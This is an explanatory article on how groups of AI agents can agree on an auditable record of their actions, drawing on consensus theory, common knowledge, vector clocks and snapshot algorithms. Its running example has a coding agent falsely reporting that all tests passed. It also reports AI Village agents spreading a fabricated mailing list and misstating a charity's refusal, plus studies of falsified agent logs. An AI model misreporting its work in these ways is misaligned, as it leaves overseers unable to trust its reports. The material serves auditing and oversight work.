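# How several AI agents can agree on a checkable account of what they did

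## What it means for agents to agree on what they did

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by editing files, running commands, sending messages or placing orders. When several agents and tools share a job, none of them observes everything, and anyone who later wants to know what they did has to piece it together from separate records. Two bodies of research are relevant to how such a group can produce one account that an outsider can check. Distributed computing has studied for more than forty years how computers can agree when some of them fail and messages get lost. A newer literature, most of it from 2025 and 2026, examines the logs that language-model agents produce.

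Take a small job. A company wants a bug in its web shop fixed, and will pay the supplier of a coding agent 200 euros once all 40 tests of the program pass. A planning agent hands out the work. The coding agent changes the code and calls the test tool twice: on the first run 3 tests fail, on the second run 1 does. The coding agent nevertheless tells the planning agent that all 40 pass. The planning agent orders the payment, the payment service makes it and sends a confirmation, and the network loses the confirmation. Afterwards the four records look like this:

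| Record | Tests | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | one run, 40 of 40 passed | 200 euros ordered, no confirmation |
| Coding agent | one run, 40 of 40 passed | no entry |
| Test tool | two runs: 37 of 40 passed, then 39 of 40 | no entry |
| Payment service | no entry | 200 euros paid |

Whether the agents' records match, whether they are true, and whether they are complete are three separate questions. The planning agent and the payment service hold different entries for the payment, though both entries are true. On the tests, the planning agent's entry is the same as the coding agent's, but it is false. If somebody corrected the coding agent's figure to 39 of 40, every line of its record would be true, but the first run would still be missing. An auditor who knew about that run would ask whether the coding agent had repaired two faults or rewritten two tests between the runs, but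 an auditor who had only the record would have no reason to ask.

Completeness here means that a record contains every relevant event. The payment service's record has no entry about tests, but it doesn't need one. Unless someone specifies beforehand which events a record should contain, nobody can show that one is missing.

### Groups that agreed on a falsehood

Larger groups of agents have also shared a false entry in practice. In the AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, models from several companies each have a computer, an email account and a stored memory, and share a group chat. In spring 2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 referred to a 93-person mailing list that did not exist and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one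 with a fitting name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed.

Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that every agent spent more than eight hours on the search. Tekofsky also warns against generalising, because the Village can show that something happens but not how often, and the newer models in it have done better. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that the false belief spread even though this group already mixed models from different companies.

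Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a later episode in which the agents' accounts differed at first. The charity Heifer International sent two replies turning down a web tool that the agents had built. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly read the reply it received as a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the group that the charity had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, the agents' accounts converged on Sonnet's mistaken one. Opus eventually told outsiders that the charity had validated the tool and was deploying it globally, even though its own memory file still contained the refusal. The conflict between the two accounts had given anyone comparing them a reason to check the charity's replies, and that reason disappeared once the accounts matched.

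### Where the records come from

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software that runs a loop, which Reid and colleagues divide into planning, acting and observing the outcome. Some of the model's text consists of tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format, such as "run the tests". The surrounding software, called the harness, recognises the request, runs the tool, and puts the result into the next prompt. It usually also writes the record of the run. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "harness" for all the code that runs between model calls, and says that audit evidence is created or lost there.

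So an error in "the coding agent's record" can come from the model or from the harness. In the example, suppose that the harness kept only the model's closing summary of its testing. Then the model produced the false figure, and the harness lost the first run. To guard against a model that misreports what it read or did, Shah and Kathrotia have harness code record each event as it happens, in a store that the agent cannot modify. Ordinary logs fall well short of this. In one study they cite, which replayed existing agent logs, approvals were rare and timestamps were absent.

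A harness can also lose events in ordinary use. SWE-agent, a popular coding harness, accepts only one tool call per message. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the whole message and tells the model to send just one. Neither the rejected message nor the rejection goes into the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found tool calls missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5, though nothing in those records is false. The study sorts the ways a record can go wrong into omission, which makes it incomplete, and rewrite (something differs from what happened) and fabrication (something never happened), which make it untrue.

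Outsiders have little independent evidence of what agents did. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) compared three harnesses and found that none had a record an outsider could verify without trusting the software that produced it.

### What signatures and hash chains prove

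Digital signatures are a common cryptographic tool for making records trustworthy. The signer uses a secret key to compute a short string from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the string against the message. A successful check shows that a holder of the secret key signed exactly these bytes. If the test tool had signed its results, the coding agent could not have passed off "40 of 40" as the test tool's own finding. A signature does not show that the signed statement is true or that the signer gave everyone else the same statement.

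A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint: for a sound function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. In a hash chain each log entry $e_i$ comes with a fingerprint computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it,

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}),$$

where $\|$ means that the two are joined end to end. Change entry 5, and $h_5$ no longer fits; repair $h_5$, and $h_6$ no longer fits, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who noted the latest fingerprint at some earlier time can therefore detect a change, deletion or insertion anywhere before that point. If nobody outside holds such a copy, the keeper of the log can rewrite an entry and recompute everything after it. Shah and Kathrotia accordingly leave an operator who can rewrite the store outside the scope of their design.

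A hash chain protects integrity, meaning that entries have not changed since they were written, but it doesn't show that they were true at the time. Dai and colleagues gave the coding harness aider a hash chain over its own record and then made it falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. A hash chain also doesn't show that a log is complete, because an event that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain. Shah and Kathrotia list actions through unlogged channels among the problems that signed, chained logs leave open.

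A file's hash is useful only to someone who can get the file. In an extreme case from the AI Village, o3 at one stage reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there, according to the summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. A language model wrote that summary, and it may contain errors.

### Faults and delays

The classical theory considers *n* participants and assumes that at most *f* of them are faulty. What "faulty" covers matters a great deal. In 1988 Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, ranked the possibilities by how destructive they are:

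- A crash fault: the participant works correctly up to some moment, then stops and does not restart.
- An omission fault: the participant follows its program, but some messages it should send never leave, or some that reach it disappear before it takes them in. With records, the term extends to an event that a participant should have written down and did not.
- A Byzantine fault: the participant may do anything at all, which includes lying and telling different participants different things. The 1988 paper treats separately the milder case in which participants sign their messages and nobody can forge another's signature.

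The term "Byzantine" implies nothing about motive, which makes it useful for describing faults in language models. In a review of 109,000 summaries of model reasoning from the Village, Tekofsky reports 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Agents made other false claims without any sign of such an intention. Both kinds are Byzantine faults in a protocol that requires participants to report what they observed.

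In the example, the coding agent's model commits a Byzantine fault and its harness commits an omission fault. The planning agent commits no fault, because it accurately recorded what it heard. The payment service commits none either, although its confirmation never arrived. Dwork and colleagues don't count a late or lost message as a processor fault, because a protocol that declares participants faulty for missing a deadline may soon declare all of them faulty if the deadline is too short. Its guarantees, which cover only non-faulty participants, would then apply to no one.

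How long the planning agent should wait for the confirmation depends on what it can assume about the network. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) describes three standard assumptions, two of which are synchrony and asynchrony. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time Δ, so a long enough silence proves that something has failed. In an asynchronous network, every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on how long it takes, so the agent can't tell a crashed participant from a slow one. No deterministic protocol can then guarantee a decision if even one participant might crash.

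Partial synchrony lies between synchrony and asynchrony. The network may delay messages arbitrarily until some unknown moment, the global stabilization time (GST), and keeps to the bound Δ from then on, so a message sent at time *x* arrives by Δ + max(*x*, GST). Participants get no signal when GST arrives. In another version, a bound holds from the start but nobody knows what it is.

A generous timeout does not solve the problem. If the timeout is ten minutes, the group may wait that long for a dead machine, while a timeout of a tenth of a second will cause it to treat healthy machines as dead. Even a well-chosen timeout can fail. Decentralized Thoughts notes that a message may reach one receiver just before the deadline and another just after, so that two correct participants act on opposite conclusions. Choosing a timeout is probably harder with language-model agents, since the same agent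 can take twenty seconds or two hours to answer the same request.

### Agreement, validity and liveness

With faults and delays in place, the theory can say what a successful outcome is. Each participant starts with an input and must settle on an output. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the usual requirements:

- Agreement: all non-faulty participants decide the same value.
- Validity: if all participants start with the same input, all non-faulty ones decide that input.
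- Termination: all non-faulty participants eventually decide. This is the standard example of a liveness property, a guarantee that something does eventually happen.

Validity rules out trivial solutions. For example, programs that always output "all tests passed" would satisfy agreement and termination without communicating with each other.

The exact form of the validity condition varies. *Recursive Energy Efficient Agreement* (2026) uses a version that requires non-faulty participants to decide on their shared input whenever they all have the same one, regardless of the faulty participants' inputs. It also describes two other versions. Weak validity applies only if no participant is faulty and all have the same input. Strong validity requires the decision to always be the input of some non-faulty participant.

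None of these forms of validity requires the output to match the facts. Suppose the planning agent, the coding agent and the test tool run a protocol to settle how many tests passed on the last run, and the coding agent is faulty. The planning agent's input is 40 and the test tool's is 39. Because these differ, the version that depends on a shared input allows any output, even 12. Strong validity allows either 39 or 40. The planning agent's 40 is allowed even if it is wrong, because the planning agent followed the protocol and so counts as non-faulty. The AI Village case is worse, because once every agent's memory contained the mailing list, any of these conditions that applied would have required the group to decide that the list existed.

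Liveness and agreement can also conflict, and most designs give agreement priority. Dwork and colleagues separate termination from the safety conditions, which are that no two correct participants disagree and that none decides against the validity condition. Their protocols maintain safety however badly the network behaves, but guarantee a decision only if delays eventually become bounded. This seems the right priority for an account of past actions, because two conflicting final accounts would leave an outsider with nothing to rely on, which is worse than a late account.

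### Deciding what to do and reporting what happened

In the classical consensus problem, the participants don't care which value they choose, as long as they all agree on one (University of Washington, *Lecture 9*, 2026). That suits a decision about the future. If the agents must settle which version of the web shop goes live, several answers may be acceptable, and the group's choice makes one of them the live version.

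Agreement can't change what happened in the past. The second test run ended at 39 of 40, and voting for 40 would not change that result. A consensus protocol can still give every participant the same copy of the log, with the entries in the same sequence. That sequence need not match the order in which things happened, because clocks differ, but the messages can establish the causal order, meaning which events could have influenced which others. The participants can also produce a quorum certificate, which contains signatures from enough of them on one value, so that an outsider can later check that they signed it. Checking whether the value is true requires separate evidence, in this case from the test tool.

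The planning agent and the payment service may both hold the entry "200 euros paid" while neither can be sure that the other holds it. This falls well short of common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

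## Two agents and a lost confirmation

The planning agent in the web-shop example has ordered a payment of 200 euros and heard nothing back. Either the network lost the order and nobody paid, or the payment went through and the network lost the confirmation. The planning agent's record contains the same entries in both cases, so the agent can't tell from its record which happened. The company may pay twice if the agent orders again, but the supplier may go unpaid if it doesn't.

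Adding more acknowledgements only moves the doubt from one agent to the other. Suppose the company wants the payment service to make a payment and the planning agent to release the fixed web shop, with both happening together or not at all. The payment service could wait until the planning agent acknowledges that it is ready. But the planning agent can't tell whether its acknowledgement arrived, so it can't safely release the shop. If the payment service acknowledges that message in turn, it can't tell whether its own reply arrived, so it can't safely pay.

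### The coordinated attack problem

Jim Gray gave this problem its usual form in his 1978 notes on database operating systems. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, trace it to a 1975 paper by Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber, and call it the first distributed computing problem to be proved unsolvable.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at the same time, and a division that attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet. The generals can communicate only by messenger. Each trip takes an hour, and the messenger may get lost or captured. On this night, every messenger gets through. How long do the generals need to arrange the attack?

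The two generals can never arrange a joint attack. Yemini and Cohen published a detailed proof in 1979, by induction on the number of messages. The proof assumes that each general follows fixed rules, so that the same observations always lead to the same action; that neither attacks if no message has got through; and that the rules never lead one general to attack alone.

1. Suppose that the generals do attack in some possible course of events. Among all such courses, pick one with the fewest messages delivered before the attack, and call that number $k$. It is at least 1.
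2. Take the last of these messages. Say that A sent it and B received it.
3. Now consider a second course of events, identical up to that delivery, in which the enemy captures this messenger and every later one. A received nothing after that point in the first course either, so A has observed exactly the same things in both. A therefore attacks in the second course too, at the same time.
4. Since A never attacks alone, B must also attack, without having received the message.
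5. The generals have now attacked after at most $k-1$ deliveries, which contradicts the choice of $k$.

The same steps apply when "attack" means "release the new version" for the planning agent and "pay" for the payment service. If neither may ever act without the other, neither ever acts. This is true however well the network works on the day, because each side has to allow for losses it could not have noticed.

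According to the University of Washington lecture notes, without the second assumption, removing the messages one by one leads instead to a protocol with no messages, in which both sides attack at a time fixed in advance. The company could likewise schedule the release and the payment for Friday noon, but then both would go ahead whatever the test results were.

### Levels of knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the result by what each participant knows, in a technical sense of "know" that requires no mind. A participant's history consists of its starting state and the messages it has sent and received, plus its clock readings if it has a clock. Participant $i$ knows a fact $\varphi$, written $K_i\varphi$, if $\varphi$ holds in every possible situation in which $i$ would have the same history. Anything known in this sense is true. The planning agent in the example does not know that all 40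 tests passed, because it would have the same history whether the coding agent's report was right or wrong.

For a group $G$ there are several ways to know something:

- Distributed knowledge, $D_G\varphi$: somebody who combined everything the members know would know φ.
- Someone knows, $S_G\varphi$: at least one member knows φ.
- Everyone knows, $E_G\varphi$: each member knows φ. Repeating the operator gives $E_G^2\varphi$, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on up to any $E_G^k\varphi$.
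- Common knowledge, $C_G\varphi$: $E_G^k\varphi$ holds for every $k$.

These form a ladder, since each level implies all the weaker ones:

$$C\varphi \Rightarrow \dots \Rightarrow E^{2}\varphi \Rightarrow E\varphi \Rightarrow S\varphi \Rightarrow D\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi.$$

In the web-shop example, the test tool knows that the last run ended at 39 of 40, and the payment service knows that it paid. Nobody in the group knows that the company paid for code that had failed a test, but the group has distributed knowledge of it. An auditor who reads both records learns it. Halpern and Moses call such a step from distributed knowledge "fact discovery", and their example is a program that detects when several processes are stuck waiting for each other.

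Acknowledgements move a fact up the ladder one rung at a time. Let φ be "the payment service has paid":

| Messages delivered so far | Level reached | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| none | $S\varphi$ | The planning agent doesn't know φ |
| confirmation | $E\varphi$ | The payment service doesn't know that the confirmation arrived |
| acknowledgement | $E^2\varphi$ | The planning agent doesn't know that its acknowledgement arrived |
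| acknowledgement of the acknowledgement | $E^3\varphi$ | The payment service doesn't know that its second message arrived |

For some tasks, a finite level is enough. In a well-known puzzle, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that she or he is muddy. Both already know that at least one of them is, but Alice thinks she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. So $E^2$ fails, and neither can ever answer yes. If the father first announces that at least one child is muddy, both say no to his first question. Each then concludes from the other's answer that their own forehead must be muddy too, and both say yes to the next question. Telling each child privately would not have helped. With $k$ muddy children, the puzzle needs $E^k$.

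### Why acting together needs common knowledge

No finite level of mutual knowledge is enough for a simultaneous attack. Let ψ be "both generals are attacking". If A attacks, it also attacks in every other situation where it has the same history, and because the protocol is correct, B attacks in all of them too. So A knows ψ, and by the same reasoning B does. Therefore ψ implies $E\psi$ (everyone knows ψ) in every situation the protocol can produce. The blog emptysqua.re spells out the remaining step, which Halpern and Moses leave to a general rule. Both generals know that this implication holds, so whenever ψ holds, everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and the step repeats without end. So whenever the generals attack, their attack is common knowledge.

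Messages that may get lost can't produce common knowledge. A fact has to become common knowledge for all members at once, because if one member knows that it is common knowledge, then it is, and all the others know that too. Suppose a fact became common knowledge after $k$ deliveries. The sender of the last message would have the same history if that message had been lost, so the fact would have been common knowledge without it. Removing the messages one by one leads to Halpern and Moses's theorem that, with unreliable communication, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would also have been common knowledge then had no message arrived. Some facts meet this condition. For example, if everyone can read the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

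Guaranteed delivery doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after ε seconds, and the planning agent sends the payment service a message with no timestamp. After ε seconds, the planning agent knows that the payment service has the message. But the payment service can't tell whether the message took no time or ε seconds, so it must wait another ε seconds after receiving it before it knows that the planning agent knows it has arrived. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another ε seconds, so the agents would never reach common knowledge, even if the delay were only a nanosecond.

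Uncertainty about timing prevents common knowledge. If delivery always took exactly ε seconds, the sending of a message would become common knowledge ε seconds later. The same would be true if both sides read one exact clock and the message included its sending time. But real clocks drift apart, and Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, nothing new can become common knowledge in a practical distributed system. By that standard, the father's announcement doesn't become common knowledge either, because the children take it in at slightly different moments.

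### What weaker guarantees allow

Computers and people nevertheless coordinate routinely. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives two explanations. First, a coarser model of time is often adequate. If a child's answer depends only on what it has heard, and the children don't have to answer at the same millisecond, we can safely treat them as having heard their father simultaneously. Second, most tasks don't require simultaneity, and their weaker requirements correspond to weaker states of knowledge.

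To define these states, Halpern and Moses describe common knowledge as a state $X$ in which everyone knows both the fact and that $X$ itself holds:

$$X \equiv E(\varphi \wedge X).$$

Several states satisfy this equation, and common knowledge is the one that all the others imply. Replacing $E$ with something weaker gives the variants. For *ε-common knowledge*, everyone comes to know within the same interval of ε seconds. For *eventual common knowledge*, each agent knows at some time. For *timestamped common knowledge*, each agent knows at time $T$ on its own clock. If the clocks never differ by more than ε, this implies ε-common knowledge. The timestamp can also be a step in a protocol, such as "the end of round 2", which suits agents that work in numbered rounds better than wall-clock time does.

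The kind of coordination available depends on the network:

| Network | Both act at the same instant | Both act within a fixed time | Both act eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages may get lost for good | no | no | no |
| Every message arrives, with no limit on the delay | no | no | yes |
| Every message arrives within ε | no | yes | yes |
| Every message arrives within ε, and both sides read one exact clock | yes | yes | yes |

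The protocols behind the "yes" entries can be very simple. In one from Fagin and colleagues, where delivery takes at most ε, General A sends the word "attack" and attacks immediately, and General B attacks on receiving it. The planning agent could release the new version in the same way, certain that the payment would follow within ε.

*Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge* (Moses and Tuttle, 1987) shows that non-faulty participants can act simultaneously if only the messages of a few faulty participants can get lost. It assumes a shared clock, communication in rounds, and omission faults in at most *f* of the *n* participants, with at least two participants non-faulty. In every round, each participant sends everything it has seen to all the others. Once it is common knowledge that somebody received the start signal, all the non-faulty participants act. No other protocol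 acts sooner in any run, and in some runs this one acts a single round after the first signal. However, if faulty participants can lose both outgoing and incoming messages, testing for common knowledge is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for large groups.

### Accepting a small chance of disagreement

Another option is to let the two sides disagree with some small probability. In the 1990s, George Varghese and Nancy Lynch worked out how small that probability can be. Their protocol runs for $R$ rounds, and an adversary decides beforehand which messages get lost. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* calls this adversary "oblivious" because it can't see the participants' coin flips.

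At the start, one participant draws a secret number, the key, at random from 1 to $R$ and attaches it to its messages. Every participant also keeps an information level. The level starts at 0, becomes 1 once the participant has heard from all the others, directly or through somebody else, and becomes $m+1$ once the participant learns that all the others have reached level $m$. After the last round, a participant acts if it knows that everyone was in favour, has received the key, and has a level at least as high as the key. The final levels never differ by more than 1, so the participants disagree only if their levels differ and the key equals the higher one. An adversary that can't see the key can cause this with probability $1/R$.

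The levels correspond to the ladder of knowledge. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that a participant at level $m$ knows $E^{m-1}$ of the inputs and nothing deeper. They also prove that no protocol can do better than $1/R$, which improves on Varghese and Lynch's bound of $1/(R+1)$. The proof builds a chain of runs from one in which nothing arrives, where a participant must not act, to one in which everything arrives, where it must. Each run looks the same as the next to one of the participants. The participant's probability of acting has to rise from 0 to 1 over the chain's $R$ steps, and no step can be larger than the permitted probability of disagreement.

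Ten rounds therefore leave a 10% chance that one side acts alone, and reducing that chance to 0.1% takes a thousand rounds. Reducing the risk also makes the two sides less likely to act when messages are lost. If losses hold both sides at level 5, they act with a probability of 5 in 10 when $R$ is 10, but only 5 in 1,000 when $R$ is 1,000.

Accidental losses are much easier to deal with than an adversary's. Suppose the network loses each message with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, and the planning agent sends its order in three copies. All three vanish with probability

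$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. If the planning agent releases the new version right after sending, the payment service will fail to hear of the order in one case out of a thousand. The planning agent still does not know whether this is that case. It has sent three messages and received none, and that is its history either way.

The planning agent can wait for a reply. Suppose the payment service pays when the first copy of the order arrives and also sends its confirmation in three copies. In 99.8% of cases the planning agent then learns that the payment went through. It receives nothing if all copies of the order are lost (probability 0.001) or if the order arrives and all copies of the confirmation are lost (0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999). These two cases are almost equally likely, so a planning agent that receives nothing should put the probability that the money has gone at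 about 50%, down from 99.9% before the wait. With single copies the figure would be 47%, so extra copies make silence rarer but leave the agent about as uncertain when it happens.

The calculation also depends on the losses being independent. If a broken connection drops every message sent in the same minute, three copies sent together are no better than one, so spreading them out over time is safer.

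### What working systems do

Engineers usually deal with a lost confirmation by making it safe to send the request again. Before its first attempt, the planning agent creates a unique request number, stores it, and attaches it to the order. If no reply comes in time, it resends the order with the same number. The payment service pays when it first receives a number and stores the result under that number. If the same number arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying, so the supplier gets the 200 euros only once, however many copies of the order arrive.

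This works only if both sides handle the number carefully. The payment service has to save the payment and the number in a single step, because a crash between the two could lead to a second payment. It must also keep its list of numbers for longer than any client keeps retrying. The planning agent must still have the number after a restart. If the agent runs on a language model, the harness should probably create the number, since a model retrying the payment may well produce a new tool call that looks like a new order. The number also lets an auditor distinguish three attempts at one payment from three orders.

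Retries don't get around the theorem. If every attempt has a fixed chance of getting through, an agent that never stops trying will almost surely succeed eventually, which moves it from the first row of the network table to the second. But agents do stop trying, and one that gives up is as uncertain as before.

Request numbers deal with one action at one service. When several systems must either all make a change or all leave things as they are, databases commonly use two-phase commit, which Gray also described in his 1978 notes. Suppose a coordinator must ensure that either the payment service pays and the web server switches to the new version, or neither does. In the first phase, it asks both whether they can go ahead. A participant that votes yes reserves what it needs, such as the 200 euros at the payment service, and writes to disk a promise to carry out whatever the coordinator decides.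 In the second phase, the coordinator decides "commit" if all votes were yes and "abort" otherwise, writes the decision to disk, and sends it repeatedly until every participant has acknowledged it.

The protocol can stall after the vote. Suppose the payment service has voted yes and the coordinator crashes before sending its decision. The payment service must not pay, because the web server may have voted no. It must not release the money either, because the coordinator may have decided to commit, and the web server may already have switched. It can ask the web server, which settles the matter if the web server voted no or has received the decision. If the web server also voted yes and has not received the decision, both have to wait until the coordinator comes back, with the money still set aside. Engineers call this blocking. The protocol gives up liveness to keep agreement, the same priority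 that Dwork and colleagues chose for consensus.

Even when nothing crashes, the participants carry out the decision at slightly different times. Halpern and Moses call this interval a "window of vulnerability", during which different sites of a database can show inconsistent histories. An auditor who copied the records during this window might find a payment without a release, though nobody had done anything wrong.

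### Whether the theorem matters to agents

Agents rarely need to do two things at the same instant, so one could object that the result matters little in practice. Halpern and Moses remark that even real generals could probably make do with less. The objection is largely right for the web-shop payment, since nobody minds if the planning agent learns of the payment a minute after the payment service makes it.

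Halpern and Moses also prove that the problem remains even if the generals don't have to attack at the same time. If messages can be lost for good, no protocol can guarantee that when one general attacks, the other eventually will too, unless it keeps both from ever attacking. The proof again removes deliveries one at a time. Agents that don't need to act simultaneously therefore still need some assurance, from the network or from endless retries, that messages will eventually get through.

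Deadlines bring the problem back. Suppose the supplier must be paid by noon, and the planning agent will use a second payment service if the first has not paid. At five to twelve, the agent has heard nothing. If it uses the second service, the company may pay twice, and the request number doesn't prevent this because the two services don't share a list. If it waits, the supplier may get nothing by noon. The agent has to decide without a reply, when the calculation above puts the odds that the first service has paid at about even.

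An account of past actions needs far less than common knowledge. To establish that the company paid, an outsider needs only the payment service's entry and some reason to trust it, such as a signature, even if the planning agent never received the confirmation. The theorem does rule out a procedure in which each party closes its books only once it is certain the other is doing so too. It also means that, until a reply arrives, the planning agent can truthfully record only "200 euros ordered, outcome unknown". With the loss rates above, an agent that wrote "payment failed" whenever no reply came would be wrong about half the time.

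## A merge decision while a test result is in transit

Agents often have to act while relevant information is still on its way to them. Anyone who later judges such a decision needs to establish what the agent could have known at the time, and a list of events sorted by clock time doesn't show that. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) works through an example from code review.

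An Orchestrator hands a patch to two agents for review: a TestRunner, which runs the tests, and a Security agent, which looks for vulnerabilities. Both report to a Committer and may send updated reports later. When the Orchestrator proposes a merge, the Committer decides whether to merge the patch. In this run, the Committer receives a report from the TestRunner that the tests passed. A further check then finds a failure, and the TestRunner sends a second report. While that report is in transit, the merge proposal arrives and the Committer merges the patch.

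In a log sorted by sending time, the failure report appears before the merge, so a reader could easily conclude that the Committer knew of the failure and ignored it. A monitor with that log would have blocked the merge, but no participant had it when the Committer decided.

### Why clock times don't settle the order

In 1978 Leslie Lamport defined which events can have influenced which others. *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026), which criticises his model of time, restates the three rules for "happened before":

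1. Within one process, each event happened before all the later ones.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If one event happened before a second, and the second before a third, the first also happened before the third.

This is the causal order. It is a partial order because some pairs of events are concurrent, meaning that neither precedes the other. In the code-review run, the failure leads to the second report being sent and then received, but the report is received after the merge. No chain of steps runs from the failure to the merge, or from the merge to the failure, so the two are concurrent.

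Clock times can mislead in two ways. If the TestRunner's clock runs five seconds fast, the log may show the Committer receiving a report before the TestRunner sent it. Perfect clocks would prevent that, but if they showed the test failing three seconds before the merge, readers might wrongly conclude that the Committer knew about the failure, when the report hadn't yet arrived.

### Counting events with vector clocks

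Lamport also proposed a counter that always increases along the causal order. But concurrent events have counts too, so a lower count doesn't prove that one event preceded another. Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. According to *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026), Fidge and Mattern invented them independently in 1988–89.

Each participant keeps a list of numbers, one for every participant, all starting at 0. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the update rules:

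- For an event of its own, a participant adds 1 to its own number.
- When it sends a message, it adds 1 to its own number and attaches the whole list.
- When it receives a message, it adds 1 to its own number. For every other participant, it keeps the larger of its own number and the one in the message.

Here is the run again, without the Security agent and the messages that handed out the patch. The numbers stand for the TestRunner, the Orchestrator and the Committer, in that order.

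| Second | Event | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TestRunner records a pass | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | TestRunner reports the pass | (2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | Committer receives the pass | (2, 0, 1) |
| 4 | Orchestrator sends the merge proposal | (0, 1, 0) |
| 5 | TestRunner records a failure | (3, 0, 0) |
| 6 | TestRunner reports the failure | (4, 0, 0) |
| 7 | Committer receives the proposal | (2, 1, 2) |
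| 8 | Committer merges | (2, 1, 3) |
| 9 | Committer receives the failure | (4, 1, 4) |

One event happened before another exactly when none of its numbers is larger than the other's corresponding number and at least one is smaller. The pass at (1, 0, 0) therefore precedes the merge at (2, 1, 3). The failure at (3, 0, 0) doesn't, because 3 is larger than 2, and the merge doesn't precede the failure either. An auditor can also see from the 2 in the Committer's clock that its information covered only the first two of the TestRunner's events.

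This evidence is only as reliable as the participants' records. If the Committer's harness had received the failure report before the merge and dropped it, the clock would look the same.

### The guard and its proof

Bollig built the idea into ZipperGen, an open-source framework in which a programmer writes one workflow and the software derives each agent's part. The programmer can attach a condition, called a guard, to a decision. The Committer's guard allows a merge only if both of these hold:

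- The latest TestRunner state that the Committer can know of concerns the patch now under proposal. In the TestRunner's history up to that state, there is a pass with no failure and no fresh start after it.
- The latest Security state concerns the same patch, and that agent's history contains a clearance with no critical finding and no fresh start after it.

The TestRunner handles one patch after another. When it begins a new one, it changes the patch name and sets its status to "pending" in a single event, so an old pass can't count for new code. The guard fails if the Committer has no information from one of the reviewers.

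To evaluate the guard, the Committer needs the reviewers' states as well as their event counts. Every message therefore carries a vector clock and a table with the sender's latest information about each participant. The receiver copies a participant's row only if the message has a higher count for that participant than the receiver does. If the failure report (count 4) arrives before the pass report (count 2), the pass report can't overwrite the failure.

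Bollig proves that the value the Committer's software computes for the guard on the spot always equals the value the formal definition gives for the full chart of events at that point. An outsider who later obtains all the events can therefore recompute the guard and must get the same answer. The main step of the proof deals with a participant receiving a message. The receiver already knew another participant's events from the first up to some point, and the sender knew them up to a possibly different point. Together they know the events up to the later of the two points, so taking the larger number gives the right count. Bollig also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

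The theorem assumes that every participant runs the algorithm correctly. It doesn't imply that the tests were good or that the merge was right. In the example, the guard lets the patch through even though a test had already failed.

The code-review guard took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, a small delay next to a language model's response time, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a scaling test with 16 conditions, going from 2 to 32 participants raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes per message. The timings exclude encoding and sending the data.

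Guards like these are easy to get subtly wrong, so Bollig had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write some from short descriptions. In the harder task, which needed a "pass with no failure since" condition, all three finished workflows gave the right result for all 27 possible histories of three updates. In one run, the model first applied the condition to the wrong agent's history, then corrected it after its own tests failed. The tasks didn't test whether the model would remember to check that the result belonged to the right patch.

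### A joint state that may never have existed

An auditor who wants the state of the whole group can get an inconsistent result by copying each agent's record in turn. Suppose the auditor copies a company's balance before a transfer of 200 euros and the supplier's balance after it. The combined record then counts the 200 euros twice. Pausing every agent during the copying would avoid this, but it would also interrupt their work.

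In 1985, K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a method that lets the work continue. It assumes that every message arrives, that messages from one participant to another arrive in the order they were sent, and that no participant crashes.

1. Any participant can start. It saves its own state and immediately sends a special message, the marker, to everyone it can send messages to.
2. A participant that receives its first marker saves its own state and sends out markers in turn, before any other message. It notes that nothing was in transit on the connection that brought the marker.
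3. On each of its other incoming connections, it saves the messages that arrive from then on, until a marker arrives there too. These messages were in transit.
4. The snapshot is finished when everyone has received a marker on every incoming connection.

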